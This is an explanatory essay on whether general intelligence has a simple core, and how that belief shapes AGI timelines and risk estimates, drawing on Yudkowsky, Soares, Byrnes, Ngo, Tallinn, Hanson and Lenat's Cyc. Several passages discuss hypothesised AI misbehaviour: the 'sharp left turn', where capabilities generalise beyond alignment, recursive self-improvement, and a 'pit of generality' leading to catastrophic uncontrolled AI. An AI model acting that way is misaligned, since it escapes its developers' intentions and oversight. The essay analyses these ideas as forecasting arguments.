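# The belief that general intelligence is simple, as a shared source of short AI timelines and high estimates of AI risk

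## What it means to call general intelligence simple

To call general intelligence simple is to claim that one compact mechanism underlies competence in nearly every field, from organic chemistry to running a company. People who reject this claim think general ability is largely an accumulation of separate skills and knowledge. The disagreement matters to forecasters because it affects their estimates of how soon and how abruptly machines will match people at intellectual work, and of how likely those machines are to act against their builders' wishes.

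Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known pessimists about advanced AI, makes the claim in item 22 of his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". He writes that there is "a relatively simple core structure that explains why complicated cognitive machines work". In his view, this core is why general intelligence exists, rather than only unrelated special-purpose solutions, and why the abilities of a sufficiently optimised system carry over to problems it never met in training. The core suits any environment with a lot of regular structure, which is why, he writes, humans can walk on the Moon. An AI is aligned if it pursues what its developers intend, including in new situations. Yudkowsky thinks alignment has no comparable core, so an AI's abilities will carry over further than its alignment does.

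"Simple" describes the structure that explains the machines, which are themselves called "complicated". The second conclusion also needs a second premise, that alignment has no core of its own, and a person could accept the core of intelligence but reject that premise. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, sets out the opposite case, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities. The item gives no date for general AI. Yudkowsky does expect fast gains in ability, but he argues for them in a different item, from the history of human evolution. The passage does not argue from the simple core to an early arrival of general AI, so anyone who does is adding a step, though it may be a good one.

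### Measuring simplicity

Computer scientists have an exact measure of simplicity called description length, or Kolmogorov complexity. An object's description length is the size of the shortest program that produces it, written K(*s*) for a string of symbols *s*.

A million decimal digits of pi and a million rolls of a fair ten-sided die both look patternless. But a program of a few hundred characters can print the digits of pi indefinitely, so their description length is tiny. For the die rolls, there is almost certainly no better way than to write out the digits in the program. Each digit carries log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits of information, so the program is about 3.32 million bits long (about 415 kilobytes). This is because there are far fewer short programs than long strings, so a random string has less than a 1 in 500,000 chance of having a description at least twenty bits shorter than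 itself.

K depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a constant, the length of a translator between them. That constant is negligible for a string of a million digits but might matter for something as short as the supposed core of intelligence. No program can compute K for every object. A short program that produces an object proves that the object is simple, but no proof can show that an object's complexity exceeds a certain threshold, even when it does. Finding a short program for general intelligence would therefore prove that it has a short description, while decades of failing to find one could only make that less likely.

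Description length also leaves out running time. A program that plays perfect chess by trying every legal continuation fits on a page or two, but no computer will ever finish computing its first move. Charles Bennett's logical depth partly fills this gap by measuring the time a near-shortest program needs to produce its output. To matter in practice, a compact core of general intelligence would also have to run fast enough on hardware that people can build.

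Simplicity in this sense also doesn't include the effort of finding the program. In the same essay, Yudkowsky gives the example of activation functions, the rules that turn a unit's input into its output. For decades most neural networks used one that trained badly in networks of many layers, until the field adopted a better one whose full definition is max(x, 0). Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, makes the same point with causal inference, which remained confusing for decades until Judea Pearl and others supplied an elegant framework. Because a short program can take a long time to find, the belief that general intelligence is simple gives less reason to expect it soon.

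### Four things that "simple" can mean

Most of the confusion comes from applying the word "simple" to different things. Byrnes holds that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which large language models (LLMs) lack. An LLM is a neural network trained first to predict text and then trained further to be useful. In the discussion under *Foom & Doom 1*, one reader asked how such a core could be simpler than the known parts of an LLM: self-attention, multi-layer perceptrons, backpropagation and gradient descent. Another answered that a description of each of these already fits in a paragraph or a page, and that Byrnes need not mean anything shorter. If so, both his core and an LLM have short descriptions, and they differ in what they can do.

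#### A short learning procedure

In this sense, the program that does the learning is simple. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) presents 200 lines of plain Python that train and run a small GPT, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. The file contains a tokenizer that cuts text into pieces, the network, the code that calculates how to adjust it, and the two loops that train it and generate text. Karpathy writes that everything beyond that "is just efficiency". A more practical version is also short. Simon Willison's *nanochat* (2025) describes another of Karpathy's projects, a complete ChatGPT-style system in around 8,000 lines. Four hours of training on a rented machine costs about $100 and produces a model that can hold a conversation.

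What the procedure produces is another matter. Microgpt has 4,192 adjustable numbers, or parameters, where commercial models have hundreds of billions, according to *MicroGPT Demystifying LLMs*. The relation between the two quantities is exact. A trained network is the output of a program applied to data and to some random starting numbers, so

K(network) ≤ K(program) + K(data) + K(starting numbers) + a constant.

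Whether the program is 200 lines or 8,000, the data accounts for nearly all of the right-hand side of the inequality, because a short random seed can generate the starting numbers. The inequality gives only an upper bound, and experiments have to determine how much of the data a network needs to retain. But it shows how a short program can learn something enormous.

#### A small amount of learned content

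On this reading, a capable mind needs to know rather little. This claim is stronger than the previous one, and it can be true when the previous one is false. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, relied mainly on code and chess knowledge that engineers put in by hand. It had little learned content, no short general-purpose learner, and no ability outside chess. Having little learned content is therefore not evidence of generality unless something else in the system makes up for the missing knowledge.

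#### A few principles behind all good reasoning

This is the reading closest to Yudkowsky's words. Nate Soares, his colleague and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise writes in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that a "simple logical structure" underlies the lessons an AI learns about thinking accurately, just as the laws of arithmetic underlie countless facts about dividing up bags of apples. The book's online supplement *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* names some principles that are already known, including the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another, and the Solomonoff prior, which gives simpler hypotheses more weight to start with.

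*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, which defends the same pessimistic outlook, offers two analogies. The first is that a few reasonable demands on a reasoner determine the axioms of probability. The second is that a machine that meets the modest requirement of Turing-completeness can carry out any computation that any other computer can, while a machine that falls just short cannot.

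Both analogies support the idea that a few rules can cover a wide range of cases, but they also show how little such rules do by themselves. A doctor cannot work out which disease causes which rash from the modern axioms of probability, which Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933. One commenter in the discussion of *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take* points out that even Rule 110, a row of cells that switch on and off according to a table with eight entries, is Turing-complete. A Turing-complete system may still do nothing useful until somebody supplies the right program.

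The pessimists mostly grant this. One commenter defending the thesis elsewhere in that discussion says that universally capable cognition is "conceptually simple at a high level" but needs a huge amount of intricately arranged data to work on. Otherwise, the commenter thinks, researchers would have worked it out last century. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* makes a similar concession by comparing intelligence to fire. Chemistry explains fire compactly, although people may never be able to predict the path of each ember. In the same way, intelligence may have compact principles even if a particular LLM turns out to have no complete short description. The supplement leaves open whether such a description exists.

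#### One statistical factor

Psychologists use "general intelligence" in another sense. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single factor, known as *g*, captures much of this correlation. In *Comments on General, Artificial, and Super-Intelligence*, Steven Pinker defends the existence of general intelligence in people, but rightly treats its implications for AI as a separate matter.

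Suppose that a mind consists of a thousand independent small skills, and that each test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests then share about 250 of the 500 skills that each one uses, so their scores correlate at about 0.5 across many people. A statistician would extract one strong factor from these scores, even though the mind has a thousand parts. Godfrey Thomson, a psychologist, made an argument of this kind in 1916. A compact core could also exist without producing a factor, because the factor measures differences between people and a core that was identical in every brain would add nothing to those differences. Correlations between test scores therefore provide very little evidence for or against a short mechanism.

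### The vocabulary of the forecasts

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), here means an AI that can do, or learn to do, nearly all the intellectual work that people can. Writers set the threshold differently. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* uses the term "STEM-level AGI" and focuses on the hard sciences. Byrnes asks whether a system could write a business plan, found the company and bring it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue with no human help. He adds that AGI is much more about being able to work things out than about already knowing them. This addition biases the definition towards the ability to learn and makes the learned content look secondary.

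A timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date at which general AI arrives, and people usually quote its median. That median depends on which event the person is forecasting as well as on who the person is. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then both at the research group Epoch AI, gave medians for the year in which US economic growth passes 5 per cent. Erdil's was around 2055 to 2060 and Barnett's was around 2035 to 2040. Erdil chose his date partly because some human capabilities look deeply complex in light of evolution.

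Takeoff is the passage from AI of modest importance to AI far beyond human ability, and it can be gradual or sudden. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines a gradual takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Byrnes expects a much sharper takeoff, with zero to two years between the point when the right kind of AI still looks irrelevant and the point when it far exceeds people. Yet his timeline, as of 2025, was "probably 5–25 years". The speed of a takeoff doesn't determine when it begins, so someone can expect a sudden takeoff many years from now or think a gradual one is already under way.

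The sharp left turn is Soares's name for a point at which an AI's abilities generalise widely and its alignment does not. In a later post, he adds that the turn is likely to break many of the alignment properties a system already had. Recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself to be more capable, could cause the turn, but it is not what Soares means by the term. He observes that humans became far more capable than other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

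### One belief behind two estimates

A common cause here is a single belief that shifts two estimates, so that they are correlated without one causing the other. Someone who comes to believe that general intelligence has a compact core may expect general AI sooner and, for separate reasons, think it more dangerous. An observer who saw only the two estimates might conclude that the early date caused the higher estimate of danger. An early date can also have that effect, since it leaves less time to prepare, so the two explanations need to be distinguished.

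*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* gives a first-hand account of how one belief leads to many pessimistic positions, for instance that attempts to correct alignment by trial and error will fail and that weaker AIs cannot do the alignment research for us. The essay traces these positions to a "simple generator", the belief that general intelligence is binary, so that a system either has it or lacks it. A binary property need not be simple, since an intricate machine can also have a threshold below which it does nothing. The commenter who brought up Rule 110 suspects that much of the wider disagreement stems from this belief, and sees signs of this in the economist Robin Hanson's old posts on rapid AI takeoff. The commenter thinks there is "no such binary intelligence property left for us to unlock".

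People can also hold high estimates of risk without any such belief. Yudkowsky and Soares state in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* that their book's core arguments do not depend on whether intelligence can be understood, even in principle. They argue that people keep making smarter computers without controlling them, and that a smart enough one will kill everyone.

The discussion below covers three competing views of general intelligence. The compact-core view is that a mechanism with a short description would by itself produce competence in nearly all domains. The accumulation view is that general ability is the sum of many separately acquired skills, tools and pieces of knowledge. The simple-learner view is that the learning procedure is short, but the competence it produces is large, detailed and learned from data.

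## The view that there is a compact core

The belief that a mind could start out small is about as old as computing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed that programmers write a child's mind and educate it, because writing an adult mind directly would take too long. He thought a machine would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage to pass for a person in conversation. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, sixty programmers would have needed fifty years to write that much. He guessed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and he hoped that the mechanism was small enough to program easily.

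Turing assumed that educating the child machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. He also remarked that mechanism and writing are almost the same thing from a programmer's point of view, so the educated machine would be large even if the child machine was small. He left open how much to build into the child machine, and one of his options was to include a complete system of logical inference.

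Modern believers in a compact core disagree about what it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think it is a structure that all effective planning and inference share. Steven Byrnes, who studies how a brain-like AI might work, thinks it is a learning algorithm that human brains run and that nobody has yet written down.

### A structure that all effective thinking shares

Yudkowsky explained his version while arguing with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, in a text chat that Soares moderated on three days in September 2021. Ngo agreed that aligning arbitrarily capable AIs looks very hard, but he was far less sure that people would have to face the problem in its hardest form. Yudkowsky asked readers not to present anything he said there as his main idea, because he talks about whatever point the other person is stuck on. His account is therefore a series of replies to Ngo rather than a finished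 theory.

Yudkowsky starts from the claim that solving a hard problem requires finding, among a huge number of possible actions, one that leads to a high-scoring result. He calls this consequentialism, a word that has a different meaning in moral philosophy. A person can find food in many environments, even though each requires quite different movements. Yudkowsky infers that something in the person must, in effect, be searching for movements that end in food. The search need not happen in a separate part. In a cat, he thinks, it consists of many habits adjusted by past failures to catch mice, so an anatomist could inspect every neuron and miss it. People can also search through imagined plans, which he says is partly why humans have spaceships and cats don't.

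If designing a car and outwitting a rival both come down to this kind of search, a machine that learns to do one of them has most of what it needs for the other. Yudkowsky compares this to a machine that learns to drive red cars and can then drive blue ones, even if its builders never showed it one, because the skill is the same. As evidence, he points out that people have a visual cortex and a cerebellar cortex but no car-design cortex, yet they design cars. Chipping flint handaxes and scheming against neighbours helped our ancestors reproduce, and the genes behind those skills also led to nuclear power stations, which never helped any of our ancestors reproduce.

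Soares and Yudkowsky both compare the core to arithmetic. Some children see that 1 + 2 = 2 + 1 and immediately understand that the order never matters, while others have to see it with apples, and then again with banknotes. Yudkowsky remembers counting "5, 6, 7" as a young child, hoping to find a clever way to make 5 + 3 equal 7. He thinks people who look for a powerful planner without consequentialism are making the same kind of mistake, and that they would stop after enough practice at spotting the pattern, but he admits he doesn't know which exercises would teach it. This leaves the argument unsatisfying, because people who don't see the pattern can't tell whether the theory is wrong or they have failed to understand it.

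Part of the structure does have exact mathematics, which Yudkowsky calls coherence. Suppose that a woman pays five apples for a trinket on Monday, swaps the trinket for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the two oranges for four apples. She has lost an apple and gained nothing, and she will lose another each time she goes round. She can avoid this by giving each good one consistent value. If the trinket is worth five apples and also two oranges, then an orange is worth two and a half apples, and she should refuse to sell two of them for four. When outcomes are uncertain, the corresponding rule is to choose the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

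EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*).

Someone who maximizes expected utility evaluates an action by multiplying the probability that it leads to each possible outcome by how much she values that outcome, and adding up the products. Under fairly weak assumptions, someone whose choices don't fit this formula for any set of probabilities and values will accept some series of trades or bets that is certain to leave her worse off.

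People don't compute this sum when they cross a room, but Yudkowsky claims that minds succeed to the extent that their parts, taken together, approximate it. In a later session of the debate, he and Ngo disagreed about why human abilities carry over to modern environments. Ngo attributed this either to people's ability to reflect on their own goals or to strong similarities between modern environments and the ones that produced those abilities. Yudkowsky answered, "The human brain is large but the coherence in it is simple." He thinks a simple pattern can carry over to situations that only weakly resemble the ones that produced it.

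Like the axioms of probability, the formula is compact but does little by itself. P has to contain everything the agent knows about the world, and no agent can evaluate every possible action.

Yudkowsky also argues that training would find this structure instead of many separate tricks. He argues that a hard problem breaks up into many subproblems, and that many kinds of search will find a set of overlapping patterns that serves all of them before finding a separate solution to each. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* adds that the mathematical structure of the world may allow only one way to build some abilities. If so, very different searches would arrive at the same design.

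He presents all this as the default outcome. He told Ngo that his model of intelligence rules out very little. For example, a shallow mind might prove the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, by memorising a great many proof patterns and searching widely. One of the miracles he considered more plausible was an AI that designs nanomachines by combining a vast number of shallow patterns, without ever learning to think generally. He grants that accumulated patterns might be enough for superhuman engineering, but expects something more general to come first.

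Ngo doubted that mathematics and seizing power are as similar as two cars of different colours. Humans evolved under pressure to survive and compete, whereas an AI that learned only mathematics might become brilliant at it and have no ambitions in the outside world. He also said that while nobody knows how different human abilities work, people will tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be too quick to assume that any thinking being can both see and hear. But he thought that Ngo, not knowing what theorem-proving requires, was making the opposite mistake and imagining abilities to be more separate than they are. Both biases are plausible, and the comparison with cars doesn't show which is larger.

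### The pit of generality

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, read the debate and pictured Yudkowsky's position as a landscape of possible minds containing a "pit of generality". Any AI that gets close enough to the edge will fall in and improve catastrophically. Bensinger, Tallinn and Yudkowsky published Tallinn's notes with Yudkowsky's comments. The two men settled on three terms: the "slide" is a stretch in which a method scales up to interesting results, the "edge" is the point of no return, and the "fall" is what comes after it. Yudkowsky was confident that a long enough slide ends in a fall, but much less confident about how fast the slide would be. For the edge, he suggested a mind like that of the mathematician John von Neumann that could also think some thoughts at high speed, read its own source code and experiment on copies of itself. He was sure that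 a mind well above that level would fall, and thought one below it might.

The pit metaphor adds the claim that each gain in ability makes the next one easier. A core would explain why one system can do many different things, but a single general mechanism could still run into diminishing returns.

Tallinn's main evidence for the pit is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Evolution made small changes to some primate brains, and soon afterwards humans were sending rovers to Mars. He mostly accepts this argument, but he was puzzled that humans then stayed at the edge of the pit for about 100,000 years. Yudkowsky offered several explanations. Humans may have run out of evolutionary pressure, or of room to scale, before further progress became easy. People who invent things like science capture little of the value they create, so few have a reason to push further. Or humans may be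 going over the edge now, by building AI.

Yudkowsky's explanations didn't satisfy Tallinn. He argued that evolution would have favoured a superintelligence that cared only about the number of its own copies, so there was still selection pressure for more intelligence. He took the long delay, and the decades that AI research has needed, as some evidence that the slide isn't very steep. He seems right to me about evolution, because Yudkowsky's last explanation would fit equally well whether or not a species stalled for 100,000 years.

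Tallinn also guessed that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, would deny that a core of reasoning differs in kind from shallow pattern-matching, and would say that there is only pattern-matching at higher and higher levels of abstraction. Yudkowsky declined to answer, saying that he didn't trust Anthropic or DeepMind enough to argue specifics with them if he thought they were wrong about such a thing. He had also told Ngo that he was reluctant to speculate in print about what current methods lack. This secrecy may be prudent if the missing piece is dangerous, but it means outsiders see only part of the argument.

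### Ngo's demand for predictions

Ngo asked what expected utility theory had successfully predicted. He said that people have often become too attached to theories that fit the known facts, and that the best protection is to make predictions in advance and see whether they fail. He argued that if expected utility is as deep as Yudkowsky thinks, it should already have produced insights in some unexpected areas.

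Yudkowsky replied that the theory's predictions are so obvious that nobody gives it credit for them. It implies that people will want some things more than others, think some events more likely than others, and act on both. He compared this with evolutionary psychology, which implies that people will enjoy sex. Without evolution, animals would have no reason to want sex more than they want to roll down hills, but a critic can still dismiss the prediction as common sense. He also counted the Apollo programme as evidence, since evolution had selected its builders for running around on the savanna.

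Ngo accepted that fitting known facts gives a theory some support. But he pointed out that probability theory, Yudkowsky's other example of something simple and deep, had also produced novel results, such as most applications of the central limit theorem (roughly, that the sum of many independent quantities follows a bell curve). Yudkowsky answered that by this standard he could count every algorithm that uses expected utility as a novel result, including the rules for when to stop searching and take the best offer, but he thought that would be too easy. He said he had to reason from facts that everyone already knows, because there are only two major examples of general optimisation to study, natural selection and humans. In his view, people who refuse to do so are relying on theories of their own without admitting it. Ngo thought the shortage of examples made it more worrying that Yudkowsky's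 theory had produced no new successful prediction about either of them.

A reader of the debate later proposed a test. Many bacteria can turn substance A into substance B and also B back into A. If selection makes organisms coherent, a bacterium shouldn't waste energy running both reactions at once, and where one seems to, biologists should find some hidden benefit. This is a proper prediction about whether evolved things avoid waste, but a bacterium could meet it without having any general intelligence.

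In the published notes, Soares gave a sharper version of Ngo's doubt that the theory could support Yudkowsky's forecast. Many people would accept that a sufficiently intelligent system will be coherent, but the forecast requires coherence even in the least capable AI that could make a decisive difference to the world. Everyday facts about what people want do little to support that stronger claim. In Soares's restatement, Ngo's alternative was that no general core exists, or that people won't find it in practice, or that the important events will happen before they do, and the success of deep learning was evidence for this alternative. Soares guessed that Yudkowsky's confidence came partly from the theory and partly from trying to imagine concretely how events could go, and finding that every plan strong enough to save the world required an AI close to a dangerous one.

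Yudkowsky didn't claim certainty. He said that if his argument were as certain as thermodynamics, he would simply tell people that they couldn't build their perpetual motion machine. He compared himself instead to someone lost in a forest who makes his best guess about which way is north and starts walking. He also predicted that a large network trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to multiply the value of each outcome by its likelihood, and use the products to divide limited resources between competing plans.

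### From many parts to one structure

Yudkowsky's early work stressed the parts of a mind. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) described general intelligence as a "complex supersystem" of specialised, interdependent processes. It arranged them on five levels: code, sensory modalities such as sight, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Yudkowsky announced the draft in April 2002, and the version he published in 2007 kept the same levels.

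This is compatible with his later view, since many specialised parts can obey one simple rule. But the earlier description suggests that anyone building a mind has to design a number of subsystems and make them work together, while the later one suggests that a training process may find the general pattern by chance, without anyone designing it.

Yudkowsky's remarks to Ngo suggest why the emphasis moved. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he had argued that complex architectures would generalise across domains. GPT-3 and similar systems then generalised more than he had argued for, with simpler architectures. He also said that the deep learning revolution, including DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, had changed his views a lot. He didn't mention the 2002 paper, so its connection to this change is a guess.

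By 2025 he and Soares were cautious about whether existing AIs have the core. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, a page of their book's online supplement, they write that AIs may need only a little more scale to reach general intelligence, just as human brains are similar to chimpanzee brains but three to four times larger. Alternatively, they write, the architecture behind ChatGPT may be too shallow for the "spark" of generality, and huge amounts of practice and memorisation may be making up for a missing component.

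*Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?* answers the objection in its title. It says that if a brother is better at one thing and his sister is better at two thousand, it is silly to insist that they are on a level footing. It adds that its argument only requires AIs to be getting better at an ever-wider range of skills. This is a reasonable reply, but it would work equally well if general intelligence were only a long list of skills, so it doesn't help the case for a compact core.

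The supplement's comparison of intelligence to fire, in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, comes closer to an argument for a compact core. Fire burned in similar ways in many places, which hinted, long before chemistry, that people might one day understand it. Yudkowsky and Soares think intelligence has such regularities. But immune systems also work in similar ways in millions of people, and explaining them takes thick textbooks. Regularity is a sign that there is something to understand, but the explanation may still be long.

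### An undiscovered learning algorithm

Byrnes thinks a programmer could write the core. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that the human brain proves the core exists, because people invented farming, computers and rockets with one brain design that fits in a small genome. He and Yudkowsky differ most clearly about LLMs. Yudkowsky thinks any sufficiently capable planner would contain the core, including an LLM if one ever became that capable. Byrnes thinks LLMs are the wrong kind of algorithm and that no amount of further training will change this.

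Byrnes explains what the core would do by contrasting three expectations about a new use for AI, such as industrial design. Economists, and others who see AI as a normal technology, expect that people will have to do research and development to fit AI to the task. LLM-focused researchers, who he estimates make up more than 95 per cent of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance, expect that other AIs will eventually do that work. Byrnes expects that the work will be unnecessary. He writes that there are eight billion copies of basically one human brain design, and that a copy that wants to do industrial design can just figure it out. He thinks a single AI design could do the same.

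Byrnes applies this to robots as well. An ordinary person can sit down at the controls of a new kind of remote-controlled robot and get much better within a few hours, without anyone launching a research project to produce a suitable brain. Byrnes therefore thinks that a powerful AI "will already be a good robotics algorithm", whereas economists expect people to invent such algorithms and LLM-focused researchers expect AIs to invent them.

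This would save engineering, but the machine would still have to learn. An industrial designer needs no special brain, but she does need years of training and methods that earlier designers worked out. Turing accounted for this when he assumed that a child machine would need as much teaching as a child. One large advantage of a machine is that its owners could train it once and then copy it. Even so, "just figure it out" includes most of what the accumulation view considers the skill to be.

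Byrnes thinks that LLM developers are working around the missing core with what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls "scale" and "schlep", meaning computing power and laborious research and development. He asks readers to imagine people with the limitations of the AIs of 2025. These people could do narrow parts of founding and running a company, but angels would have to step in repeatedly to assign tasks and keep the project on track.

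The obvious objection is that if such a powerful algorithm existed, somebody would have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that technologies with extreme profit potential rarely arrive in a sudden breakthrough that could have come many years earlier. He gives a few exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics that has long carried a million-dollar prize and may still turn out to have an elegant proof. The suitcases are weak evidence, because few people were looking for a better suitcase, while companies have spent billions of dollars looking for better AI. The Riemann hypothesis is a closer match, but nobody knows whether it has a short proof, or any proof. These examples make it plausible that a simple core has gone undiscovered, but the evidence that one exists has to come from the brain.

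Other critics say that a new paradigm would be just another kind of machine learning, or that LLMs would discover it. Byrnes replies to the first claim that learning algorithms can differ enormously, and that he expects the new one to be far more capable for the same computing power and far harder to align. As for the second claim, he expects LLMs to help with the discovery much as earlier research tools have. But it matters little to him whether they make it by themselves, because he is concerned with what happens afterwards.

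He states that LLMs will never get there on their own, but doesn't argue for this in the essay. He adds that he could be wrong and that the answer should come quite soon. If an LLM founded and ran a large company with no human help, that would refute his claim that LLMs are the wrong kind of algorithm for such work, although there might still be a much more efficient algorithm that no one has found.

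## The view that general ability is an accumulation of many parts

People who hold the accumulation view think an industrial designer gets nearly all of her ability from years of training. In their view, she has learned thousands of facts, methods and rules of thumb, and no single discovery would give a machine all of them at once.

### Knowledge as the source of competence

*On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) is the classic statement of this view. Edward Feigenbaum had helped build the first expert systems, programs that apply rules supplied by human specialists. Douglas Lenat had written programs that looked for new ideas in mathematics. The paper's "knowledge principle" holds that a program does a hard task well mainly because of what it knows about that task. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought only a small part of this knowledge could apply across fields without losing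 most of its power.

Their main example was Dendral, a program from the 1960s that worked out how the atoms in a molecule fit together. For the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, 42,867,912 structures are possible in three-dimensional space. Rules about how many bonds each atom forms cut this to 14,715,814, and rules of thumb for reading a mass spectrograph cut it to 1,284,792. First principles of chemistry removed only another 16 per cent. Then rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance data cut the remaining million or so to one. Specific knowledge clearly saved a great deal of searching, but the last set of rules also used a new measurement of the molecule, so some of the reduction came from better data.

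Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that researchers already had a good enough understanding of the reasoning methods that intelligence needs, such as deduction and analogy, and lacked only the knowledge to apply them to. They dismissed the hope of finding "the Maxwell's Equations of Thought", a reference to the few equations that cover all of classical electromagnetism. They also considered it vain to hope for a neural net that was big enough.

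Lenat and Feigenbaum knew that expert systems failed badly outside their own fields. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might decide that an old car with reddish spots had measles. They argued that human flexibility also comes from knowing a lot. According to their breadth hypothesis, people in an unfamiliar situation fall back on more general knowledge or draw analogies with distant subjects. An engineer facing a strange circuit can use general electronics, look for the equivalent of a leak in a water pipe, switch the circuit off and on, or remember what was wrong with her car.

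### The Cyc project

Lenat had already begun to test this idea in 1984, when he started Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand in a form that a computer could reason with. He and Feigenbaum estimated that people know about a million things of this kind, and that entering them would take about two hundred person-years, $50 million and a decade. After that, they expected the program to learn faster by reading than its staff could type, and to reach human-level breadth and depth of knowledge about a decade later. Beyond that point it would have to learn by doing its own research. They said they were less sure of this timetable than of the knowledge principle.

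*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how Cyc's staff found knowledge to add. They looked at pieces of text and asked what the writer had assumed readers knew. If a text says that a horse entered a barn while "its head" was still wet, "its" refers to the horse, but if the text says "its roof", "its" refers to the barn. To work this out, Cyc needed to know that animals have heads, that each normally has only one, and that barns have roofs. It could then combine rules such as "people love their children" and "when something makes you happy, you smile" to conclude that a man watching his daughter's first step is smiling.

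By 1995, a hundred person-years of work had produced about a million hand-written rules covering some 100,000 concepts (Lenat, *CYC*, 1995). The 1987 estimate was in larger units than rules, so Cyc may still have been short of its target. The project continued for decades, eventually reaching a total of about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, according to Yuxi Liu's essay, quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025). This was ten times the labour and four times the money that Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected, and the takeoff in learning never came. Liu, in *Cyc*, finds no evidence that the system has general intelligence, and adds that the company's secrecy made matters worse.

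Cyc did find some commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing after learning from an organisational chart that two people had once sat next to each other. But the company's staff were still interviewing experts and reading documents to prepare the system for each client. A program that had passed Lenat's threshold would have done most of this reading itself.

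Cyc tested several ideas together, so it is hard to say which one was at fault when it failed. The philosopher Jack Copeland had warned in *CYC*, in the 1990s, that Lenat was underestimating the problems of logic and of deciding what kinds of things exist. If Copeland was right, competence might still come from knowledge, but not from knowledge written by hand as logic. Cyc's failure is stronger evidence against the claim that a few million facts are enough to make a program start learning by itself.

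### A mind with no single principle

Lenat wanted to combine one enormous store of knowledge with fairly ordinary reasoning. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, thought reasoning was as varied as knowledge. In *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), he asks what magical trick makes people intelligent and answers, "The trick is that there is no trick." He attributes intelligence to many imperfect methods. When one fails, a person can switch to another, which is why people rarely make mistakes as bad as leaving a room by the window.

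Minsky came to this view partly by building a robot in the 1960s. Singh (2003) recounts in *Examining the Society of Mind* how Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students wanted the robot to copy structures made of children's blocks. They ended up writing hundreds of small programs for seeing, grasping and moving, and no single method worked well alone. For example, the robot could rarely make out a block's shape from the camera image unless it also used knowledge about which objects were likely to be there.

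In the theory that followed, a mind consists of "agents", each about as simple as a small subroutine. One kind, the K-line, works as a memory. When a person meets a problem like one she has already solved, a K-line can reactivate the agents she used before, so that she starts with the old solution and some memory of the wrong turns. Singh notes that few people have tried to build much of this, partly because Minsky presented it in fragments. The theory has therefore never had a test like Cyc's. The robot showed that the methods of the 1960s were inadequate by themselves, which is much weaker than showing that no single method could be adequate.

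### Hanson's side of the 2008 debate

Robin Hanson based a forecast about AI on this view of minds in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias. In one thought experiment from the debate, a company called UberTool claims that its tools will soon cut its costs so far that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of success. Yudkowsky replied that it would have to be doing something on the scale of the invention of animal or human brains.

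Hanson doubted that any AI project would have something on that scale. In *I Heart CYC*, a post from December 2008, he sided with Lenat, writing that "architecture is overrated" and that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little (quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*). In *Debating Yudkowsky*, he points out that science changed the world without any change in the architecture of the brain. Science needed enough people, communication and activity, and he suspects that many earlier attempts failed because they were too small.

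Hanson had made a related argument ten years earlier, in a message that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted on a mailing list. If AI depended on half a dozen big insights, he wrote, somebody could write them on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good at programming AI as anyone else. Since this was plainly false, he concluded that there must be many little insights that take years to learn. Yudkowsky answered with a finding from biology, that the sizes of the mutations behind an adaptation follow an exponential distribution. If insights did too, most would be small but the largest tenth would account for about a third of the total progress, which supports a position between Hanson's and Yudkowsky's more than it supports either of theirs.

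The one-page test still works quite well. Karpathy's 200 lines of Python contain the main ideas behind ChatGPT, and a person who understands them is still far from able to run a leading AI laboratory. But the test measures how much engineers need to know, and a mechanism can be compact even if building it takes a lot of skill.

Hanson concludes that no one project will leap ahead and that competitors should stay fairly close together, because a company might keep one great insight secret but would find it much harder to keep thousands of small ones secret, or to produce them all in-house. Hanson also expected AI projects to trade content with one another. A commenter under *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* thinks Yudkowsky did better on this, because developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch and reuse very little. But the commenter sides with Hanson on whether human content matters,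 since the most useful systems rely heavily on imitating people.

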